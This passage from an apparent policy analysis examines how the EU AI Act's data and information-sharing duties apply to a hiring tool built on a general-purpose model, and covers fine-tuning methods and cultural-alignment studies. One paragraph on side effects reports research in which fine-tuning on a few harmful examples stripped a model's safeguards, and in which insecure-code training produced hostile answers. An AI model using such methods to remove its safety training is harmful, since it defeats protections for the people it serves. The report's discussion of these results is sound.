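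To discover the problem, the company needs different target scores. It could ask experts to assess a sample of applications with the country of training hidden. Records of later job performance would be less useful, because they exist only for the people employers hired.

### What each kind of rule can secure

A rule on performance can address many causes of failure, including some that inspecting the pretraining data would not reveal, such as damage from later training, a model that is too small for its languages, and badly written instructions. It also allows unusual solutions that work, such as an Arabic model trained mostly on English. The software company can comply without seeing anyone else's data.

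But a test measures only agreement with its target scores, so someone has to check where those scores came from. A rule on data can require this, and Article 10 partly does by obliging providers to examine their data for possible biases. A data rule can also reveal likely weaknesses before anyone has built a test. The experiments with Persian facts suggest that a model trained on almost no text about care work in Italy will probably lack some local knowledge.

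The case for regulating pretraining data is therefore stronger for rules that require enough material about a setting than for rules that require the data's proportions to match it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that more data remain necessary but don't guarantee that a model will reason appropriately about a local culture. As long as nobody knows how much text is enough, a legal minimum for pretraining data would be largely a guess, whereas the company can find out within a few weeks how its tool scores 100 real nurses.

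## Who is responsible: developer, system provider or deployer

The information needed to judge the hiring tool's data is split among three companies. The model developer knows what is in the pretraining data, the software company knows what the tool is for, and the employer knows who applies. The AI Act makes the software company, as the system provider, responsible for meeting the data requirements in Article 10. The developer mainly has to supply information, and the employer is responsible for the data it feeds into the tool.

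### What the developer has to disclose, and to whom

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists three descriptions a model developer must prepare. The fullest is the technical documentation, which the developer gives on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that intend to build on the model get a shorter set of documents, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

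Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documents for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page does the same for the documents that system providers receive. Both cover the training data, but Annex XII covers much less:

| Fact about the training data | Who is sure to get it |
|---|---|
| Type of data, such as text or images | System providers and regulators |
| Origin of the data | System providers and regulators |
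| Methods of cleaning and filtering | System providers and regulators |
| Number of data points | Regulators only |
| Scope and main characteristics, which would include languages and regions | Regulators only |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Regulators only |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias | Regulators only |

Annex XII sets only a minimum. Under Article 53, the documents must also give system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to comply with their own obligations. If Article 10 covers pretraining data, the software company can argue that it needs to know how much of that data is in Italian. The developer can reply that it spent a lot of money finding the best mixture of languages, and that the same article protects trade secrets. This reply is weaker when the company asks about the model's limitations,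 because a developer that knows its model reads Maltese badly can tell customers so without revealing how it mixed the data.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for model developers, puts all these items into one form. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver and Bommasani, explains that the form marks who each item is for. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, developers give system providers their items without waiting for a request. They release the regulators' items only when the AI Office asks, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Even regulators start with fairly short descriptions. The copy published by Dastra, a compliance software company, recommends 400 words for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices.

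This arrangement could be unfair to the software company. Suppose an Italian authority doubts that the hiring tool's model was trained on enough Italian text. It obtains the developer's description of the training data through the AI Office and finds that the data contain very little Italian. If the authority also adopts the broad reading of Article 10, it could penalise the software company for a shortage that the company had no way to check for before launch.

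The public summary, by contrast, should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights under EU law, according to the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her books needs the names of the sources. An applicant who suspects discrimination arguably has a legitimate interest too, but a list of sources won't help her much.

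### What the bank's hiring tool lacked

Punzi and colleagues show what proving compliance involves for a company. For the tool designed with Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of a high-risk system's technical documentation, into 94 requirements and 488 questions.

One question is whether the provider can see how the tool computes its scores, including the parts of the calculation that other companies' components perform. With a closed model, the provider can report its own test results and cite the developer's model card, a short document on the model's uses, tests and limits. With an open model, it can also examine the scoring method.

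Another question concerns the candidate features that the provider assumes will predict good work. The provider can investigate this without looking inside the model by removing an item from the CVs, such as a career break, and checking how the scores change. The provider needs an open model to look inside and see which words influenced a score.

The provider also has to consider what happens when the developer updates the model. If the software company tested the tool in March and the developer replaced the model in June, the March results may no longer apply.

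Punzi and colleagues trace much of the missing evidence to the difference between the two annexes. A detailed account of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices would help a system provider meet its duties, but under Annex XI only regulators receive it. The provider can't easily reconstruct this account because developers have most of the data, computing power and bargaining power. The Code's form follows the annexes closely, so it doesn't give providers this information either.

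The gap also affects applicants. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer depends on the software company for that explanation, and the software company depends on the developer.

Article 10 alone poses a smaller problem than one might expect from the 488 questions. The questions on that article concern only testing data, which the provider collects itself, so it could answer most of them from its own records. The broad reading would add many more questions about pretraining data, few of which could be answered. The researchers have not yet tried their questions on a tool in use, so nobody knows how many would remain unanswered.

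### The written agreement

Article 25(4) is the Act's main remedy for missing information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*). Since July 2026 the list of supplied parts has expressly included AI models. Officials in the European Parliament had pushed for this change, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

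The duty applies to both the developer and the software company. If the company accepts standard terms under which the developer promises no help, both may be breaking the law, although only the developer could have changed the terms. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which would help small customers, but Punzi and colleagues reported that it had not yet done so.

The article doesn't list the facts that a supplier must share. For Article 10, Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another paper for CERRE, proposes that suppliers could provide:

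- the type and general content of their data
- any quality checks, improvements and bias corrections they made
- their methods of managing the data, from collection onwards
- where available, quality measurements, records of the data's composition, known gaps and the results of bias tests
- the same facts separately for training, validation and testing data, if they used the data to train a model

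This goes well beyond Annex XII. A record of composition could show the software company how much of the data is in Italian, and a list of known gaps could show any gap in care work. But the words "where available" would let a developer that never looked for gaps report none.

Schnurr proposes that developers share more sensitive information with fewer parties. A developer could publish general facts, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show its data sources only to a regulator or a trusted third party. For the hiring tool, such a third party could count the Italian documents about employment and report the total. The contract could provide for this, but Article 25(4) gives no clear basis for a developer to inform a regulator instead of its customer. Schnurr also wants suppliers to announce some changes unprompted, since a customer can't ask about a model update it hasn't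 heard of.

#### How much can the software company demand?

Schnurr argues that a supplier should have to answer only requests that the customer needs for a specific obligation, because developers could otherwise face many speculative questions. This seems reasonable, but it makes the duty to share depend on the unsettled meaning of Article 10. If pretraining data count as training data, the customer needs to know their composition. If the article covers only the customer's testing data, the developer can say that Article 10 doesn't require the customer to know anything about the pretraining data. The customer could still ask about known weaknesses, which it needs to know about to manage risks under Article 9 and meet the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

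Trade secrets are another possible ground for refusal. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, which covers the written agreement. A developer would therefore have to rely on other laws and on recital 88, which says that sharing should not compromise suppliers' trade secrets. It would probably succeed in withholding the data themselves, but have more difficulty withholding a list of languages in which the model performs badly.

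Long supply chains make the agreement harder to use. Many companies rent models through a cloud service, so they have a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get what it needs from its own suppliers. This is practical because a software company can't negotiate with firms it doesn't know about. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't address those earlier links. The cloud company might have to give the software company an answer about Italian, but the article doesn't clearly oblige the developer to give the cloud company that answer.

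CERRE's project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. A direct-contract rule would suit large suppliers, but Schnurr's practical argument for it is still sound.

### Help for a company that takes over a system

Article 25(2) covers a different situation, in which a company becomes the provider of a finished system by putting its own name on it, changing it substantially or giving it a high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but has to cooperate closely with the new one. The July 2026 amendment lists what this includes where relevant:

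- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

A retailer that adapts a hiring tool for shop jobs to use for promotions might benefit most from the original provider's list of known failures. The provider may already know, for example, that the tool underrates people who have had only one employer.

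The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is understandable, since a company that sells a tool for sorting customer emails shouldn't have to support every employer that uses it on job applications. But the new provider then has all the duties of Article 10 and no right to information under this paragraph, even though the system was never designed for its new purpose.

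The original provider's duty to help may rarely apply to general assistants. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer that uses an assistant for hiring becomes the provider only if the original provider had set clear limits on its use, and those same limits probably release the original provider from the duty. The duty would then apply mainly to systems with a narrow, harmless purpose whose providers did not rule out high-risk uses, and to systems that were high-risk from the start.

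Article 25(4) has no such exception for companies that supply models and other parts. Schnurr would add one, letting a supplier exclude high-risk uses in its terms. The exclusion wouldn't apply if the supplier had marketed the model for such uses, or had known about the customer's high-risk system and accepted it.

### What a breach can cost

Before the 2026 amendment, the Act did not list failure to cooperate under Article 25 as a finable breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, shows a new entry for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). The entry is in the same list as breaches of the main duties of system providers and deployers, so the maximum fine is also €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The maximum is therefore €60,000 for a software company with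 a turnover of €2 million and €300 million for a model developer with a turnover of €10 billion.

The new entry refers to "providers and operators". A model developer is a provider under the Act, but a firm that only sells data sets may be neither a provider nor an operator, so it could have a duty without a matching fine. It is also unclear how readily national authorities would act against a large foreign developer. The Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, but Article 25 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems.

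A developer that breaks Article 53 faces a separate set of fines, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* covers alongside the general ones. The Commission imposes these fines, and their maximum percentage and amount are the same as for the general ones. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, so an applicant in Bari doesn't have to wait for an official to notice the problem.

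The software company keeps the duty in Article 10 regardless of these fines. An authority can fine the developer for wrongly withholding information, but the software company still can't lawfully sell a tool if it can't show that the tool complies. Articles 25 and 26 start to apply to hiring tools at the same time as Article 10. Until then, the software company has to rely on Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate.

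### The employer's share

Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose. Article 10 uses almost the same wording, but it is harder to apply to input data. A single CV represents one applicant, and the employer controls neither who applies nor what they write.

An employer that uses a recruitment tool still controls much of what goes into it. The employer might upload only the first page of each CV, cutting off the qualifications of people with long careers. It might write a job description that leaves out the night shifts, or run English CVs through a poor translation program. In each case, the tool would receive different input from what the software company tested.

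Representativeness matters most when the employer supplies examples. Suppose the tool lets each employer upload the CVs of ten excellent nurses so that the model can look for similar people. If all ten trained in Italy, the tool may give lower scores to equally good nurses from Romania. The employer chose those CVs, so Article 26(4) should apply to them. The software company still designed a feature that makes this mistake easy, and its instructions should warn employers about it.

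Employers have other duties relevant to the data. Teichmann explains that they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its automatic records for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk. An employer could find a pattern in those records that testing before launch had missed, such as the tool rejecting every applicant from one nursing school.

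The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes it easier for employers to look for such patterns. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect or correct bias. The Omnibus notes that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in other systems and in models. It therefore lets deployers and model developers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct serious bias. It doesn't require them to check for bias, and they must not give other parties access to the data. The employer could tell the software company that the tool underrates applicants of Moroccan origin, but couldn't send the records behind that finding.

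### Principles for dividing the work

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties between the companies: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. They can be tested on the hiring tool.

Under the principle of control, each company is responsible for what it can change. The developer chooses the training data, the software company writes the instructions and scoring criteria, and the employer decides which documents go into the system and whether a recruiter checks the results. This supports requiring the developer to deal with gaps in the pretraining data, because nobody else can.

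Foreseeability partly supports the opposite conclusion. A developer can foresee that its model will work less well in some languages than in others, but it can't foresee that a customer will use the model to score care workers in Calabria, or know what recruiters there look for. The software company can foresee these things, or at least ask about them.

The developer sells access to its model, the software company sells the tool and the employer saves its recruiters' time. Because all three benefit, the principle that those who profit from a risk should share responsibility for it doesn't help much in choosing between them. It does give a reason to hold the companies responsible rather than the applicants, who didn't choose the tool and shouldn't have to discover its faults.

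Which party is most capable depends on the task. A developer has far more money and computing power, but a software company with customers in Calabria can more easily obtain real applications. Testing by the developer can also cost less overall. If 500 companies each spend €10,000 to test how well the same model reads ordinary Italian, they spend €5 million on nearly the same answer. The developer could run the test once for perhaps €50,000 and share the result with everyone (all figures are invented).

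The principles therefore support making the developer responsible for general tests in each language, and the software company responsible for tests on particular jobs and applicants. Teichmann divides duties similarly, assigning transparency and safety to those who train models, and risk management and oversight to those who adapt or use them. The Act mostly follows this division, but it doesn't guarantee that the software company will get the results of the developer's tests in each language.

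#### Disclosure instead of direct duties

A stricter law could require developers to make their models work equally well for everyone. Raman and colleagues prefer disclosure and testing to prescribed outcomes.

Raman and colleagues argue that disclosure alone can change behaviour. Police forces have suspended or substantially altered crime-prediction systems after audits found racial disparities, and companies have changed products after well-publicised audits. A developer that must publish its model's results by language would have a reason to improve the worst ones beforehand. They also accept that transparency can do harm when it exposes sensitive information.

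In the EU, the software company must meet Articles 10 and 15 whatever the developer discloses, so it has to act on what it learns. The developer mainly risks losing sales, so disclosure puts the least pressure on it where the gaps are likely to be largest. Publishing poor results for German could lose it a large market, but poor results for Maltese, which has roughly half a million speakers, might lose it almost no sales.

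A legal minimum for performance in all 24 official EU languages would give developers a stronger reason to improve their models in the less widely spoken ones. But a developer might respond by excluding Maltese from its supported uses, which would leave Maltese employers with fewer tools to choose from. Publishing the results for each language seems the better first step, since nobody could set a sensible minimum without them.

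### When one company fills both roles

If the AI company that trained the model also sells the hiring tool, it has the duties of a model developer and those of a system provider, including Article 10. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties for models apply even when the model is built into a system. No information has to pass between companies, and the company can't claim that it doesn't know its own training data.

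Supervision is also simpler when the model and the system come from the same company or corporate group, because the AI Office alone supervises the providers of most such systems. Exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure, regulated products such as medical devices, and courts. A hiring tool normally falls under the AI Office. The office can inspect premises, examine data, and order the company to give access to the system and explain it. It can fine a company for breaking any applicable rule in the Act, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys certain orders. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

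An AI company that makes a high-risk product itself has the best view of the pretraining data, but not of the employer's applicants, so it would have to collect local applications like anyone else. This arrangement could also harm competition, because a developer that sells its own hiring tool has a reason to tell rival toolmakers as little as possible about the model they all use. The written agreement under Article 25(4) therefore matters more when the developer competes with its customers.

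### When anyone can download the model

If the software company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can test the model as much as it likes, study how it reaches a score and keep the same version for years, so that no update invalidates its results. But it may get even less documentation than a customer of a closed model.

Under Article 53(2), developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and technical details, don't have to prepare the documents for regulators or for system providers. They still have to publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and because that category depends partly on whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the largest open models may not be exempt. Teichmann notes that the Act doesn't make clear how open a model must be to qualify.

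Article 25(4) suggests the opposite. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require a developer that published its weights to have an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on them, including companies it has never heard from. Schnurr's condition that there be a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would avoid this, but the software company then usually couldn't demand anything from the developer.

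Teichmann explains the lighter duties by the principle of control, since a developer that releases its weights can no longer decide who uses them or how. This is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for someone else's badly designed hiring tool, but a weaker reason to excuse it from describing the training data, which it controlled completely and which don't change after release. The audit of open releases described earlier found that developers seldom volunteer this information.

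Raman and colleagues would extend disclosure duties to websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face. These sites could help show which products depend on the same model, but they usually know no more about the model's training data than the software company does.

### Usage policies and unsupported languages

Under Annex XII, a developer must give system providers documents stating which tasks its model is for, which kinds of system it suits and which usage policies apply. In practice, developers also use these documents to pass on responsibility for uses they haven't tested.

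Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, for example, lists eight supported languages, including Italian, German and four other official EU languages. Meta treats use in any other language as out of scope, but lets companies fine-tune the model for further languages if they take responsibility for doing so safely. A company that wants to sell the hiring tool in South Tyrol would have some assurance about both local languages. For Romanian CVs, it would have to fine-tune the model and make sure it is safe, or leave those CVs to recruiters.

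This division is fairly reasonable, because the software company learns of the limit before it chooses the model. Publishing results for a few languages without mentioning the rest is less helpful. A company that relied on Anthropic's table of language scores couldn't tell whether the model was bad at Maltese or Anthropic had left the language out.

Policies often allow high-risk uses only with human review. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, education and credit, so a hiring tool was acceptable if a recruiter reviewed its results. Such a policy doesn't clearly rule out high-risk use, so it probably wouldn't release a provider from the duty to help under Article 25(2). Human review also doesn't make up for unsuitable data. If a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications,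 she won't see a nurse whom the tool wrongly ranked 60th.

A developer can also state in its terms that customers are responsible for complying with the law. This changes little for Article 10, because the software company is already responsible. It doesn't cancel the developer's own duties either, since Schnurr concludes that the parties can't waive Article 25(4) once it applies to them. They can only agree on how the developer will help. For Maltese, the agreement might state that the developer has no test results and will give the software company enough free access to the model to produce some.

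## Fine-tuning a model for its setting

If the hiring tool scores some applicants badly, the software company can train the model further on examples from the setting of use. It would then have at least some training data that it chose itself and can show to an authority. This requires either an open model, whose weights the company can download, or a developer that offers fine-tuning through its API. With an API, the company uploads its examples and uses the resulting model over the internet, usually without holding the weights.

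### The methods and the data they need

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, but uses local documents such as Italian job advertisements, care regulations and newspapers. It usually takes billions of tokens, and the experiment with Persian described earlier used about 60 billion. It can teach a model a language and a good deal of local knowledge, but it doesn't directly teach the model how to score a CV.

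Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the right outputs. For the hiring tool, an input would be an application with a job description, and the output would be an expert's score. A few thousand pairs are often enough for a narrow task. This method can shift a decision threshold. For example, if the model gives 60 points out of 100 to care workers whom experts would give 75, training on the experts' scores raises its scores for similar applicants. The method teaches large bodies of facts poorly, because a few thousand applications mention only a small part of those facts.

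Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request. Suppose one summary of a CV mentions "an unexplained gap of two years" and another says that the applicant was caring for a parent. Local raters choose the better summary, and training makes the model more likely to write that kind. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − log(p(B) ÷ p₀(B))])

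A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected one. An answer's probability is p under the model in training and p₀ under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the original. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. The formula uses only the raters' choice and has no measure of correctness, so the method suits tone and norms better than facts.

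| Method | Typical data | What it changes most |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens of local text | Language and general local knowledge |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of inputs with correct outputs | Skill at one task, decision thresholds |
| Preference training | Thousands of answer pairs, or many more, with a choice between them | Tone and norms |

A company can use any of these methods to adjust all the model's weights, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. LoRA leaves a table of weights W as it is and learns a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

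W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The company can store this correction, called an adapter, separately from the model. It could keep one for nurses and another for engineers.

### Regional models

Some organisations have used these methods to build models for a whole region. AI Singapore, for example, made most of its SEA-LION models by further training other developers' open models in Southeast Asian languages. But learning the language may not be enough. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that regional models are often "fluent but foreign", because they have learned the local language but still reflect American values. A likely reason is that the preference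 data used in later training have come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking raters.

An Italian regional model could therefore write excellent Italian and still favour applicants who promote themselves in the American style. It would also have little room to improve on the leading general models' Italian, since they already do almost as well on Italian exam questions as on English ones.

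A regional or national model may be more useful for its documentation. The Swiss institutions that released Apertus in 2025 published the means to reconstruct its training data, so a system provider could count the Italian documents about care work. However, Apertus is much less capable than the leading closed models.

### Training on survey answers

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models directly how opinions differ between countries. They used LoRA to train seven open models on the World Values Survey. Each example gave a country, a question and the possible answers. For example, 15% of people in Andorra said they were very interested in politics and 28% said not at all interested. Training moved the model's probabilities for the answers towards these shares.

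The researchers used 6,841 such examples from 46 countries, then tested the models on other countries and questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a scale where 1 means that the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as people's:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, countries used in training | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| Questions used in training, new African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 |
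| New questions, new African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.823 |
| The same average with the wrong country names | 0.599 | 0.786 |

The gains extend beyond the training examples, but the last row suggests that the model learned less about countries than it seems. When the researchers replaced each country's name with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786, so more than four-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which country the question was about. The model had mostly learned how people's answers to survey questions are usually distributed.

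The training also helped with a different survey, Pew's global polls. The same model picked a country's most popular answer 56–57% of the time, up from 45–47%. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success with 3,362 questions from opinion surveys. The training reduced the gap between models' and people's answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and also worked for surveys and groups not in the training data.

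All these tests still consist of survey questions. Cao and colleagues caution that their results don't show the training makes a model less biased in general use. A company that trained its model to predict Italians' opinions about work would have no good reason to expect better scores for nurses.

### Training on preferences from several countries

Preference training is closer to what a product does, because people judge whole answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment data set, which contains choices by about 3,500 people in five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree instead of treating one rater's choice as everyone's.

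Agarwal and colleagues could not afford to recruit raters in every country they wanted to cover. They selected 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. This produced about 500,000 artificial comparisons based on real people's opinions.

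The team used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested them on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which describes national cultures using surveys of middle managers. One dilemma is whether to give bonuses on merit or equally. Training brought each model's average scores closer to its country's, reducing the error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could have been chance. Giving the model the country's GLOBE scores often didn't help.

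Indian raters also noticed a difference, judging the trained model's answer more typical of their country than the original's about 72% of the time. Japanese raters did so 71% of the time. The figure in Brazil was 58%, too close to half to rule out chance. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, so raters would probably notice less difference in ordinary use.

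Basing the data on real people seems to help. In a comparison for India with equal numbers of examples, training on the survey-based data reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data from invented characters. Results on the dilemmas are better evidence of general learning than results on a second survey would be, because the dilemmas required whole answers and came from a separate framework, but none of the models had to score a job applicant.

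### Side effects

Training a model for a country can make it treat people there as more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of Calabrian recruiters mark applicants down for a career break and 40% don't (invented figures). A model that learns the majority view may mark down everyone with a break, at every employer. Training can also shrink the differences between countries. Agarwal and colleagues' DPO-trained models retained about 18% of the variation between the five countries' GLOBE profiles. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data retained 30%, so the loss came partly from the training method.

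Reproducing local opinion accurately can also be the wrong goal. Some survey respondents thought that men had more right to scarce jobs than women, and the researchers deliberately kept such views in their data. The trained models' answers on gender equality still moved little towards the countries' scores, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change. An Italian hiring tool should not adopt such views, since EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring whatever local recruiters prefer.

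Small groups are hard to serve because there may be few people to collect data from. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find enough raters in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the recruitment site they used. If the software company collected 10,000 applications and 5% came from people trained outside the EU, it would have 500 from this group, but perhaps only 20 of those would be from nurses. Fine-tuning could then raise the tool's average accuracy while making it worse for those nurses.

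Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safety training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, warn that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples. They found that ordinary, harmless data could also weaken safeguards, though less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code.

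Users won't ask the hiring tool for bomb recipes, but the safety training that makes it refuse such requests may also stop it from commenting on an applicant's pregnancy. The company would have to repeat its discrimination tests after fine-tuning, even if the original model had passed them.

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce a model's general ability. The models trained on the artificial comparisons did about as well as before on MMLU, the exam-style test. But the medical version of Llama 3.1 mentioned earlier understood medical jargon less well than the general version. A company can't tell from the size of its data set which result it will get.

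The company also has to start the work again when the underlying model changes, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained on. It can reuse its applications, but it must pay for new training and tests. The newer general model may also do better without fine-tuning than the old one did with it. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet models closed most of their gap in Yoruba in about two years without customers training anything.

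### What fine-tuning changes under Article 10

The applications the company uses for fine-tuning are clearly training data under the AI Act, and any it sets aside to decide when to stop training are validation data. The company can make both sets sufficiently representative because it decides what to collect. If it has too few applications from care workers from Calabria, it can look for more.

The company also has to record why employers originally collected the applications. People send CVs to get a job, so the company needs a lawful basis under data protection law for using them to train a model.

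Fine-tuning also makes it much easier to argue that the tool qualifies for the presumption in Article 42, which covers systems trained and tested on local data. An authority could still object that nearly all of the tool's training data came from elsewhere.

Fine-tuning does not change the pretraining data, and under the broad reading of Article 10, the company is still responsible for them. It could argue that the law allows a combination of data sets and that its 10,000 applications influence the scores far more than their small share of the text suggests. The experiments on bias transfer described earlier gave mixed results, so this argument is strongest when the company also has test results showing that no bias from pretraining remains.

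### When the company becomes a model provider

The software company is already the provider of a high-risk system. Fine-tuning may also make it the provider of a new general-purpose *model*, which would bring documentation duties.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

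Fine-tuning the hiring tool would take far less computing power than this. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. Ten thousand applications contain about ten million tokens, so going through them three times means processing 30 million. If the developer trained the model on ten trillion tokens, a third of that is about 3.3 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. Even continued pretraining on the 1.14 trillion Italian tokens used to train the Italian-built model mentioned at the start would fall well short.

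A customer often doesn't know how much computing power the developer used. If it can't estimate this either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A customer that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the customer also takes on the duties for such models. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the developer may count as the modifier, because control over the weights is an important factor.

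The guidelines say that this approach may change as companies use more computing power to modify models. The Commission appears not to have revised the threshold so far, and its FAQ says that those who modify a model become model providers only in ["exceptional circumstances"].

An outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, considers judging whether a modified model counts as new by comparing its behaviour with the original's, either in overall capabilities or in answers to individual questions. This would catch a small modification with large effects, but according to the study, it is hard to say how much change makes a model new.

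The threshold doesn't affect Article 10, which applies to the hiring tool however little computing power the company uses. An employer that fine-tunes the finished tool on its own past decisions can't rely on the threshold either. Hacker and Holweg explain that such training can be a substantial modification of a high-risk system if the system's original assessment didn't cover the training and the training affects compliance. The employer would then become the system's provider, and the past decisions it used for training would have to meet Article 10.

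### Comparing the model before and after

Hacker and Holweg consider computing power too crude a test on its own, since a small amount of biased data can do a lot of harm. Writing about a draft of the Commission's threshold, they propose keeping the one-third rule but adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of who the change could harm and how. A company would become a model provider if the review found a major new risk, even if it had used very little computing power.

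Under this test, the software company could become a model provider if it fine-tuned on 10,000 past decisions that favoured men, but probably not if it fine-tuned on 10,000 applications with carefully checked scores. For a hiring tool, the extra duties would add fairly little, because the company already has to examine its data under Article 10. They would matter more for uses outside the high-risk list, such as car insurance, where Article 10 doesn't apply.

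Their proposal for dividing the work, which they call federated compliance, is more useful here. The developer tests the original model in general conditions, and the company that adapts it tests the result in its own setting. Someone then runs the same tests on both versions and looks for differences. Suppose the company takes 500 applications and makes a second copy of each that changes only the country of training (the results are invented):

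| Version, with the same instructions | Recommended if trained in Italy | Recommended if trained abroad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 42% | 30% | 12 points |

Eight of the 12 points appeared with the fine-tuning, so the company should look for the cause in its own examples. If the gap had been 12 points in both versions, the cause would not be the fine-tuning, but it could be either the developer's model or the company's instructions, and this comparison can't separate them. The developer's general tests might not help, because bias sometimes appears only when the instructions include realistic details about an employer.

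The comparison could also affect who pays compensation. The EU's revised product liability rules cover harms such as injury and damage to consumers' property, but not discrimination, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law and other national rules. Hacker and Holweg argue that after a substantial modification, the original developer should be liable for discrimination only if its own model produces the same or very similar results. In that case, the developer and the company that adapted the model would be jointly liable.

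All this requires access to the original version, which a developer may have withdrawn by the time an applicant complains. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies of their models. If a developer had deposited no copy, new legislation could presume that the original model was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise, for instance by showing evidence to a neutral third party. Until something like this exists, the software company would be wise to save the original model's scores for its test applications before fine-tuning.

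## Changing the system and testing it locally

The software company behind the hiring tool can also keep the model's weights as they are and change its instructions, the documents it reads, which job applications it handles and who checks its scores. The company can try most of these changes within a few days. None of them alters the pretraining data, so the company needs evidence from local tests that the finished tool works for the people it scores.

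### Stating the setting in the instructions

Instructions work best for facts, such as the 110-point scale for Italian degree marks. Local values and habits are harder to state in an instruction. Researchers have mostly tested a crude approach called cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer like someone from a particular country.

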